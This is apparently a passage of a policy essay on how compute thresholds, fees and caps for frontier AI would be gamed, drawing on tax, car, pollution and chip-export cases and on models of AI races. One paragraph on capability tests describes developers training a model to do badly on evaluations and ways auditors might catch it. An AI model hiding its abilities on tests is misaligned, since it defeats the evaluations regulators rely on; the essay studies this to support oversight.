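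The August and November posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Both treat risk assessment as essential in the long run but recommend simpler limits first. As stopgaps, Westover would accept a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on research compute at zero or 10% of its level at the end of 2026.

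Some of Westover's objections are weaker against Amodei's November outline than against a rule about deployment alone. Amodei would assess security risks and cover training and internal use, so a model that was too easy to steal could be a reason to stop. The objection about unprincipled judgements applies to both. METR had eleven weeks of unusual access to study a narrower question, how fast one company's models were improving. Its team was not unanimous and allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Telling a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe from a 2% one would be much harder.

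## Gaming at the threshold

Developers can plan their training runs around a published threshold. Suppose that crossing a compute threshold costs a developer $1.5 billion in fees or lost time, and that each extra tenth of the threshold's compute is worth $0.3 billion to it. A run 20% over the threshold brings in $0.6 billion more than a run at the threshold but costs $1.5 billion more, so the developer does better to stop at the threshold. The extra compute is worth more than the crossing cost only if the run is more than 50% over.

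The government could split the $1.5 billion into five steps of $0.3 billion, at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the threshold. The unprofitable range above each step would then be only a tenth of the threshold wide. The table gives run sizes as multiples of the threshold.

| Planned run | Run under one notch | Burden | Run under five steps | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | $0.3bn |
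| 1.45 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.45 | $0.3bn |
| 1.55 | 1.55 | $1.5bn | 1.5 | $0.3bn |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | $1.5bn | 3.2 | $1.5bn |

If developers' plans are spread evenly over these sizes, the same number of developers cut back under both rules, because five ranges of 10% add up to one of 50%. But those who cut back give up an average of 25% of the threshold's compute under the single notch and 5% under the staircase, so the staircase reduces the compute lost to bunching to a fifth.

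This result assumes that each extra unit of compute is worth the same up to the planned size, which might be true if a fixed supply of chips sets the limit. A developer may instead have planned to stop where more compute no longer pays, in which case it loses very little by giving up the last units. Five steps then narrow each unprofitable range only to 45% of its former width, and the total compute lost doesn't fall, though the value that developers lose still falls by more than half. Smaller steps reliably reduce the value developers lose by bunching, but they don't always reduce the amount of bunching.

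Neither rule changes the behaviour of a developer that plans to go far past the threshold. In the table, the company planning 3.2 times the threshold pays $1.5 billion and trains the model it had planned. A notch set well below the frontier mostly restrains developers that are behind the leaders.

### Taxpayers who stop just short

Economists measure bunching at a threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the data farther away, then comparing that curve with the data just on either side. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) does this for Pakistan's income tax, which applied one average rate to a person's whole income and raised that rate at each bracket. For a self-employed person earning 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income added 12,500 rupees in tax.

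A version of the study is a chapter of Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. It uses all of the about four million personal returns filed for the tax years 2006 to 2009. At four of the upper notches, the excess of self-employed taxpayers just below the line was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the smooth curve. The most responsive people reported about 10% less income than they otherwise would have.

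Even so, 51% to 86% of the taxpayers expected to be just above those lines stayed there, although reporting less would have left them with more money. Many seem to have misunderstood the tax. Of the people just above the lines, 15% to 30% worked out their own tax inconsistently, compared with 5% to 10% of people just below. These mistakes became rarer over time, especially among people who filed every year. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without inattention and other obstacles, bunching would have been two to seven times as large.

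Frontier developers have few of these obstacles. They employ lawyers, plan each run months ahead and have far more at stake than a Pakistani shopkeeper. The Pakistani figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how strongly companies would respond to a burdensome compute threshold.

### Carmakers and the last tenth of a mile

Products offer a closer comparison, because companies design them with the rule in mind. The US Gas Guzzler Tax charges $4,500 for a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 for one rated at 14.4. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) found that, among models subject to the tax between 1991 and 2009, 150 were rated just high enough to qualify for a lower tax and 99 fell 0.1 miles per gallon short. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

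The bunching was larger at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax begins. Among cars within one mile per gallon of that line, 82% were above it, compared with the 57% expected from the overall distribution. Light trucks, which are exempt, showed no such pattern at the tax lines, and neither did cars too efficient to owe the tax. Models with higher sales were more likely to be on the lower-tax side, which makes sense if a redesign costs the same however many cars the company sells.

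Carmakers settle a car's engine, weight and body years ahead, but learn its exact fuel-economy rating only when they test prototypes. They can then make small changes, such as reprogramming the gearbox, using slicker lubricants or fitting panels that smooth the airflow. Sallee and Slemrod studied this in Canada, where the government announced new taxes and rebates in March 2007 with little warning, after carmakers had already designed that year's models. Of the models that had been close to a better bracket and changed their fuel economy for 2008, 26 ended up at or just past the threshold and 3 just short of it.

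These changes save fuel, but at a high cost. Over 150,000 miles, a car that gets 14.5 miles per gallon uses about 72 fewer gallons than one that gets 14.4. A carmaker would spend up to $900 per car to achieve that, or about $12.50 per gallon saved. Sallee and Slemrod calculated that the last-minute changes did more harm than good.

A threshold can also make the regulated harm worse. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that drop in steps as a car gets heavier, so a carmaker can get an easier target by adding weight. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) estimates that carmakers made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier for this reason, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. The paper estimates the loss at around $1 billion a year.

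A cap on research's share of compute has the same weakness if idle chips count towards the total. Ito and Sallee do find that adjusting the target to the product spreads the cost of compliance more evenly among firms, although letting firms trade compliance does this better.

### Plants that promise to stay small

US air pollution permits resemble a licensing regime for AI more closely, because crossing a threshold triggers a set of duties. Under the Clean Air Act, a factory or power station is a "major source" if it emits, or could emit, 100 tons of any air pollutant a year, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Who Has to Obtain a Title V Permit?* The threshold is lower in areas that miss air-quality standards. For hazardous pollutants, it is 10 tons a year of any one or 25 tons of all of them combined, according to an archived version of the page.

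Major sources have to meet tighter technical standards, renew their permits more often and undergo more inspections. In polluted areas, they must also buy offsets for new emissions. Whether a plant is a major source depends on its potential to emit, which is determined by its design, its pollution controls and any permit limits on how long it may run.

A plant that could exceed the threshold can therefore ask for a binding limit that keeps it below, becoming a "synthetic minor" source. EPA's *True minor source and synthetic minor source permits* explains that the plant chooses whether to take the limit, but once it does, it is legally barred from operating as a major source. The public can comment on the permit before it is issued.

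*Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) uses permits for 46,348 plants in nine states, about half of them in Illinois. The plants bunch below the thresholds at 10, 25 and 100 tons. In the model that fits the data best, a plant that would otherwise have potential emissions between 100 and about 124 tons shrinks to 100 tons to avoid becoming a major source. This gap is similar to the one between 1.0 and 1.5 times the compute threshold, but narrower.

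The economists haven't yet published estimates of what the bunching costs or how much pollution it prevents. Their slides show that plants near the line emit only about a fifth of their potential, so a plant can lower its potential on paper by accepting limits it was never going to reach, without changing its real emissions.

Emissions may even rise. A court filing by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, quotes EPA's "significant concern" about plants with adjustable controls. Such a plant could take a limit just below the major-source line, then run its controls less hard to save money and emit more than before. In 2024 EPA restricted some major sources of hazardous pollutants from switching to the lighter rules, but Congress overturned the restriction. Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026) reports that those plants have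 been able to reclassify again since 2 January 2026.

### Exempting what already exists

The Clean Air Act has another threshold, based on when a plant was built. It requires new coal plants to install expensive equipment to control sulphur dioxide but exempts plants that already existed, unless their owners modify them in ways that raise emissions. This raised the cost of building new plants relative to keeping old ones. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, explain that the rule can raise pollution in the short run if owners keep old, dirty plants longer or run them harder.

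*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by comparing boilers under different state rules. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the exemption raised a boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points, even 30 years after the law passed, and exempt boilers also ran more. If a boiler would otherwise have had a 3% chance of closing each year, that difference would raise its chance of lasting another 20 years from 54% to 74%.

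Before the Clean Air Act, people expected a coal plant to have an economic life of about 30 years. By 2012, more than three-quarters of US coal capacity was older than that and almost 40% had passed 40 years, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*. The law's exemption for existing plants was probably only part of the reason. Owners also had a strong incentive to protect the exemption, for instance by describing upgrades as the routine maintenance that the law allowed.

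A limit on new training runs would tempt developers in much the same way. A company whose largest model predates the limit could keep improving it with post-training and describe each improvement as an update. The older model would gain value because rivals could no longer train a match for it. Keeping an old model in service is less harmful in itself than keeping an old boiler, because old models are usually less capable than new ones. The danger depends on how much capability a developer can add to an old model without starting a new run. Counting all the compute that goes into a model, as Aguirre proposes, would close most of this loophole.

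### Chips built to fit the export rules

The closest case in AI is the US Commerce Department's October 2022 rule requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for processing speed and one of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made the A800 and H800 for sale in China by cutting the connection speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second while leaving their processing speed almost unchanged. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so the slower connections hampered training, but engineers could write software to work around much of the problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It built DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, on V3.

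The department rewrote the metric in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and adopted a score that multiplies processing speed by numerical precision. It also limited the score per unit of chip area, so that sellers couldn't avoid the rule by using many small, dense chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

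Nvidia kept both the H800 and the H20 just under a threshold, but it reduced very different capabilities to do so. The H800 had the H100's processing speed but less than half its connection speed. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing score, which made it much less useful for training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and the 2023 rule didn't count memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The 2023 rule was therefore much better at restricting training than inference.

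Policy then changed for reasons that had little to do with the metric. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. That summer it agreed to let sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the department began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below a set limit. These include Nvidia's H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20.

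Sastry and colleagues list evasion and circumvention among the risks of compute controls, and they recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control. Such updates can be slow. Officials took a year to replace the 2022 metric in the chip rules, and the largest training runs could grow fourfold in that time.

### Training runs near 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

A developer could control the size of a training run more precisely than Nvidia or a carmaker can control a product, because it can track the total compute during training and stop at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether it would want to depends on how burdensome crossing the threshold would be.

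The duties that California and New York attach to 10^26 FLOP don't force a developer to delay a run. Suppose they cost $50 million a model, which may well be too high. If each tenth of the threshold's compute is worth $300 million to the developer, exceeding the threshold is unprofitable only for runs less than 2% above it, so there would be little bunching. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a tenth of that might be worth only $30 million. The same $50 million cost would then make it unprofitable to exceed the threshold by less than about 17%. So any bunching at the existing thresholds is more likely among smaller developers near the EU threshold than among frontier companies near the American one.

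Outsiders would struggle to see bunching in either place. Sallee and Slemrod could detect it because they had exact ratings for 249 models right beside a line. If ten training runs fell close to a threshold, eight or more would be on the low side about 5% of the time by chance. Outsiders also have to estimate the compute behind most models, and if an estimate could be off by a factor of two, they can't tell a run 5% under the line from one 5% over.

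A single model below a threshold is also weak evidence of gaming. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, but a company might choose that size so that customers can run the model on their own machines. Regulators could see runs bunching under a binding limit if developers had to start reporting their compute far below it. In Aguirre's proposal, for instance, reporting starts at a hundredth of the cap.

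Capability tests are easier to manipulate than compute totals, because a developer can train a model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator could catch this by having testers fine-tune the model on AI research tasks, which tends to bring out hidden abilities, or by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform.

### Gaming a graded rule

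Replacing a notch with a proportional fee removes the gap above the threshold, but companies can still reduce what they owe without slowing down. The two designs differ in who gains from this and by how much. A fee of $50 million for each tenth of the threshold would collect $1.5 billion from a developer at three times the threshold. Under that fee, a developer at 1.1 times the threshold saves $50 million by relabelling a tenth of the threshold's compute as customer service. Under the single notch, the same relabelling saves $1.5 billion, thirty times as much.

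A notch gives a developer at three times the threshold no reason to relabel a tenth, because it would still be far over the line. Under the fee, the same relabeling saves it $50 million, as it would any other developer. A graded rule therefore gives every developer a modest but constant reason to cheat, so auditors have to check all of them, including those far from any threshold.

Relabelling is common wherever two categories face different taxes. As the Gas Guzzler Tax reached cars rated between 20 and 22.5 miles per gallon, their share of the car market fell sharply, while light trucks in the same range became much more common. Sallee and Slemrod take this as a sign that carmakers designed vehicles to qualify as trucks. They also report that Chile taxed cars far more heavily than panel trucks and soon had panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

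AI companies would have more room for this because research and customer service use the same chips and often the same models. They could also stockpile before a rule begins. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a requirement to spend all their compute on customers might generate large amounts of training data beforehand and use it later. Companies could also stockpile before a fee or cap with a published starting date, and a longer phase-in would give them more time to do so.

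Companies can also split up to escape a rate that rises with size, or shrink to qualify for an exemption. An exemption for small firms can bring back a threshold at the bottom of an otherwise gradual rule. California's carbon market exempts firms that emit less than a set amount. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, finds that 40% of firms qualify for the exemption and that many cluster just below the cutoff.

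A legislature can avoid most of that clustering by turning the notch into a kink, exempting the same initial amount of compute for everyone. Companies would still gain by splitting up, since two companies get two allowances.

Moving an activity is often easier than hiding it. Some US counties face strict ozone limits and others don't, and many firms have plants in both. The working paper *Intrafirm Leakage* finds that these firms increased pollution at their unregulated plants and moved plants out of regulated areas. Together these shifts fully offset the cuts at the regulated plants. The effects were strongest in highly productive firms and in industries whose products trade easily over long distances. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, which strengthens the case for charging the company instead of the site.

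### When stopping at the line is the point

Bunching doesn't always mean that a rule has failed. If regulators knew that any run above a certain size was dangerous, developers who stopped just below that size would be doing what the regulators intended. The H20 comes fairly close to this case for training, since Nvidia had to give up most of the chip's processing power to stay under the threshold.

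Nobody knows where the threshold for frontier models belongs, so bunching just below it achieves much less than it would if the right threshold were known. A developer that cuts a training run from 1.2 to 1.0 times the threshold removes only a small part of the risk, while a developer at three times the threshold adds much more risk and makes no cut. Bunching under a fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because runs of that size produce more capable models every year.

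An AI regulator could adapt the synthetic minor permit, used in air regulation, for developers that want to stay below the licensing threshold. It could exempt a developer from licensing if the developer accepted a binding limit on its total training compute, which its cloud provider would enforce and report. The developer would avoid the cost of a licence, and the regulator would get a verified limit instead of a training run that ended just below the threshold. The limit would have to cover the compute the developer actually uses, and fall as algorithms improve. Otherwise it could have the same weakness as the air permits, which let a plant promise to stay below a level it was never going to reach.

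## Effects on the race between developers

Developers respond to each other as well as to regulators. A rule can change who leads, how much risk companies take to stay ahead, and whether they trust their rivals to hold back. Two rules that cause the same delay can therefore have very different effects on the race.

### Racing to the precipice

Much of the literature builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013 as *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

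The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself.

1. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.
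2. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains xse/μ.
3. The cut also adds x to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it x/n.
4. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). If that is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1.

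| Whose capability teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make the race more dangerous. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Adding teams can reduce the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

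Knowledge of rivals' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every developer's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, choosing a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between developers. If e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses 60% safety, and one that is 0.3 ahead chooses 30%.

### Adding taxes, caps and penalties

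The 2013 model has no regulator. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a price for compute, which developers divide between performance and safety. A fee that raises this price leads identical developers to buy less compute for both purposes, so it can make the race more or less safe. The fee helps only if safety gets harder quickly as performance improves. When safety and performance respond equally strongly to extra compute, a 1% gain in performance must reduce safety by more than 1% for the same safety spending. Exempting safety research from the fee would probably avoid much of this problem.

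Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. More resources per firm always speed up the race, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Restricting compute can therefore backfire. With few competitors, extra resources may let developers spend more on safety as well as speed, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

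Fear of a larger disaster may not slow companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which rivals race even though they expect to lose money once they count the risk of disaster. A disaster hurts the first company to deploy and the second equally, so its cost doesn't affect whether a company prefers to be first or second.

For example, suppose that building the AI costs $100 billion, that it is safe with probability 80%, and that a disaster costs each company $1 trillion. If the follower gets 20% of the market, the companies in the model race once the market is worth $208 billion, but racing is profitable only above $469 billion. If a disaster costs each company $2 trillion instead, the second threshold rises to $781 billion and the first stays the same.

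A penalty that falls only on the company that deploys first would raise the $208 billion threshold, and so would sharing the gains. If the follower got 40% of the market in the first example, both thresholds would be $625 billion and the suicide region would disappear.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a fee within the same model. An intermediary would arrange deals in which companies share compute or data. It would charge them for the extra danger and spend the money on alignment research. Joining would be voluntary. The scheme fails if too much of the funded research also improves capabilities.

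*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the most detailed model of a common cap. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on capabilities research during the period between the automation of AI engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses top experts in every field. They race because each counts only a third of the danger it adds, and because a head start improves a company's odds of winning the market. The incentive to get a head start explains most of the racing if full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and somewhat less than half if it carries a 25% risk.

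| Scenario, at 75% full-speed risk | Research share | Duration | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows as far as the best common rule requires | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | Differs by company | 57% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

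One company slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. The best common rule is close to a moratorium on capabilities research. If the risk at full speed is 25%, this rule lowers it to about 4%. A much looser cap still removes a good part of the risk.

In this model, a safety requirement does less if it doesn't limit speed. If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

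The risk figures are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, and the companies in the model earn nothing from customers during the race. Economists also disagree about how rivals respond when a single company is cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if the company's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, a small step back by one company makes its rivals speed up if the market prize is small relative to the rest of the companies' value, and slow down if it is large.

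### Leaders and followers under each instrument

These models mostly treat developers as equals. To see how each policy affects unequal developers, suppose the leader has two units of research compute and the follower has one, and both would grow fourfold a year without a rule. The leader is then six months ahead. The table shows their positions one year after a rule begins. The head start is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level at the growth rate the rule allows.

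| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 6 months |
| Fixed ceiling of 2 units | 2 | 2 | None since month 6 |
| Ceiling of 2 units that doubles yearly | 4 | 4 | None from month 12 |
| Each company may at most double yearly | 4 | 2 | 12 months |
| Share cap that cuts research compute to a quarter | 2 | 1 | 6 months |
| 100% fee, elasticity of 1 for both | 4 | 2 | 6 months |
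| 100% fee, elasticity of 0.5 for the leader and 1 for the follower | 5.7 | 2 | 9 months |

A fixed ceiling helps the follower most, because for the first six months it restricts only the leader. A limit on each company's growth helps the leader most. It keeps the ratio between the two companies at two to one, but the follower now needs a year to double.

A cap on the share of compute used for research preserves the ratio between two companies' research compute only if both were using the same share before. Suppose the leader has 200 units of compute and uses half for research, while the follower has 100 and uses 80%. The leader has 100 units of research compute to the follower's 80, or 1.25 times as much. If a cap limits both to 15%, they have 30 and 15 units, so the leader has twice as much.

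A fee affects the best-funded company least, and that company may not be the leader. If an unprofitable start-up leads and a rich conglomerate follows, the two companies' elasticities in the last row are reversed. The leader then ends the year with 4 units and the follower with 2.8, which cuts the head start to three months.

A capability trigger applies to the leader first. If it requires three months of testing, the leader's head start falls from six months to three. It returns to six when the follower reaches the same level and has to do the same tests. If the trigger stops development indefinitely, the follower catches up in six months, as it does under a fixed ceiling.

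Waiting periods can also work against the leader. If the leader sells a new model before its own researchers may use it, a foreign rival outside the rule could use that model for research the day it goes on sale.

### When a closer race is more dangerous

In the 2013 model, when developers know each other's capabilities, the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks. A fixed ceiling on compute would narrow the lead but leave the prize for winning, so companies could still compete by skipping safety tests. Jensen and colleagues similarly find that subsidies that bring developers closer together lead them to cut corners if safety gets much harder as performance improves, but not otherwise.

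A company that is well ahead can also slow down and spend the time on safety. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". A company with a rival two weeks behind can't do this for long.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how a close race can instead encourage restraint. In their model, two companies continuously choose their speed while a safety threshold rises steadily. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

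If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Under mutual restraint, the follower races to catch up while the leader goes a certain distance past the threshold and waits. Once the follower catches up, both hold back, unless they are already so far above the threshold that they prefer to race.

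This model also reverses the earlier result about information. If companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so having more information only leads them to take more risks. AI companies can respond, so the later result is more relevant to compute disclosures and embedded auditors.

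The best experimental evidence is about the developer that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in a game where an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

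Players took about as many unsafe moves when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more when behind and fewer when ahead. People playing a game may behave differently from companies, but the results suggest that a rule that locks in a large gap between developers could make the one behind more reckless.

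A closer race is most dangerous when the first company takes most of the market, safety work greatly slows development, and rivals can't see what the others are doing. It is less dangerous when a rule limits every company's speed, or when rivals fear the same disaster and can watch each other. Competition can even slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that some companies may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments.

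### Rushing before a rule

Companies may also rush to act before a rule takes effect. Suppose a government announces that it will restrict coal in ten years. Mine owners expect to sell less later, so they sell more now, which lowers the price and increases pollution. Economists call this the green paradox.

The evidence for the green paradox in energy is mixed. A 1990 US law announced limits on power stations' sulphur emissions starting in 1995. In *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) found strong evidence that coal prices fell after the announcement and some sign that power stations burned more coal, but no evidence of a shift to coal with more sulphur. They concluded that the mechanism may have been at work, but that market conditions and other regulations prevented the paradox.

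Landowners have given clearer examples. The US Endangered Species Act restricts logging where endangered birds live. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied North Carolina forests that could attract red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines. Owners could avoid the restrictions by felling their trees before they were old enough for the birds. In data from the 1980s, owners who were more likely to face restrictions harvested younger trees. In later work, Lueck and Michael found little sign of this in the 1990s.

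List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimated in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* that owners developed land about a year earlier if it was on a map of proposed habitat. Landowners could develop quickly and cheaply, whereas power stations faced many other constraints on burning coal.

AI developers fall in between. They are already moving fast and short of chips, so they can't speed up much without taking compute from something else. A developer that splits its compute equally between research and customers would gain about seven weeks of growth by moving a fifth of the compute that serves customers to research, and six months by not serving customers at all. It might also cut safety testing to finish a run in time.

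The length of the notice period would probably matter more than any rush to train before a ban. If a government announces a ban on larger training runs one year ahead, normal growth will quadruple the size of the largest run before the ban begins. A rush that adds 20% makes it 4.8 times as large. With three months' notice, normal growth adds only 41%. Tightening a limit in gradual steps also leaves companies less to gain by beating any one date, although it gives them longer to stockpile training data.

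The woodpecker rule resembles a capability trigger more than a dated ban, because its restrictions depend on somebody finding a bird. Owners responded by keeping the birds off their land. An AI developer could similarly avoid the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous capability. A regulator can limit this by requiring tests at fixed points in training.

### Agreements between rivals

Rivals could avoid much of this by agreeing to slow down together. The usual obstacle, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described it in July 2026, is that companies may all be safer if everyone slows, but each fears losing if it slows alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, regardless of what the other does.

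Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be less hopeless than that. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country lowers the risk by rushing too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so the country may prefer to hold back as well. This is a stag hunt, in which cooperation can last without enforcement once each side expects it. Cooperation breaks down if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

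The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what turns one game into the other. In their *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) experiments, players could give up money to help their group reach a target. If the group fell short, everyone suffered a large loss. Groups usually cooperated when they knew the target, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they didn't know the exact target, cooperation collapsed.

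Suppose, for example, that each player in a group of ten loses $15 if the group misses its target, and each unit of contribution costs $1. If everyone knows the target is 150 units and the group has 149, the last unit saves its giver $15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each unit raises the chance of success by one percentage point. That is worth only 15 cents to the giver, less than the $1 it costs, though it is worth $1.50 to the group as a whole.

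In a follow-up experiment in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply at a certain level of uncertainty about the threshold. A small reduction in uncertainty might therefore achieve nothing, while a slightly larger one could make cooperation much easier.

Nobody knows which level of AI capability is dangerous, which makes it hard for governments to sustain an agreement to stay below that level. They could agree on a compute limit instead, as in the MIRI draft, but a training run just above the limit wouldn't cause a disaster by itself. They would therefore have to penalize crossing it, for instance by agreeing that everyone else may resume development at once. Better capability tests could make both diplomacy and regulation easier if they narrowed the range of possible danger points enough.

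Another approach is to simplify the bargain. Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argue that countries negotiating over climate change should agree on a common carbon price instead of a separate cap for each country. Their argument is about bargaining, whereas Weitzman's is about uncertain costs. Every country wants a larger allowance when caps are separate, but under a common price a country can't ask for a lower burden without lowering everyone else's too.

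Suppose five countries can each spend money on restraint, and every dollar brings $2 of benefits, shared equally among the five. A country that spends a dollar alone gets 40 cents back, so it spends nothing. If all five agree to match the lowest offer, the country with the lowest offer can spend one more dollar and get $2 back, because the other four do the same. Each country then has a reason to offer more.

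Caps on frontier compute would be especially hard to divide between the United States and China. Equal caps would let China catch up, and caps based on current use would lock in the American lead. A common fee avoids this choice, but governments could offset the fee by subsidising their own developers, which economists call fiscal cushioning. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can trace these subsidies.

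*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a simpler quantity to agree on, the time between releases. At first, each company would leave at least two weeks between frontier models. The minimum would grow by two weeks after each release, up to a limit of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The proposal is based on nuclear arms control, in which the two superpowers accepted ceilings and then phased reductions. Anyone can check a release date, no company gives up much at any step, and all of them can speed up again if one cheats.

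The plan has two weaknesses. The post estimates that frontier releases come every four to six weeks, so a two-week minimum would hardly matter at first. More seriously, the plan limits releases but not development, so companies could keep using stronger models internally. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement had a similar gap. In 1972 it froze the number of missile launchers, but the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile.

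### The American lead over China

The main argument against the United States slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates, based on its own judgement, that the US lead is about four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. The second figure is larger because Chinese developers distil American models and use methods American researchers discovered.

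Suppose the US leads by six months and Chinese developers would need a year to catch up if American progress stopped. They would then be moving at about half their present pace without new American advances to follow. The US might therefore be able to halve its own pace and keep its lead. But if Chinese developers kept their full pace while the US slowed to half, they would catch up in a year. How much China relies on American progress therefore matters as much as the size of the lead.

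Axios reports that US companies and policymakers worry about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and are catching up with US models. Carlsmith supports efforts to slow AI when safety requires it, but lists unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian governments as one of the main ways such efforts could do harm.

The AI Futures Project replies that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing to superhuman AI might hand it to China almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most. An article in Lawfare adds that knowledge leaks to competitors, so a leader that accelerates often helps them catch up faster.

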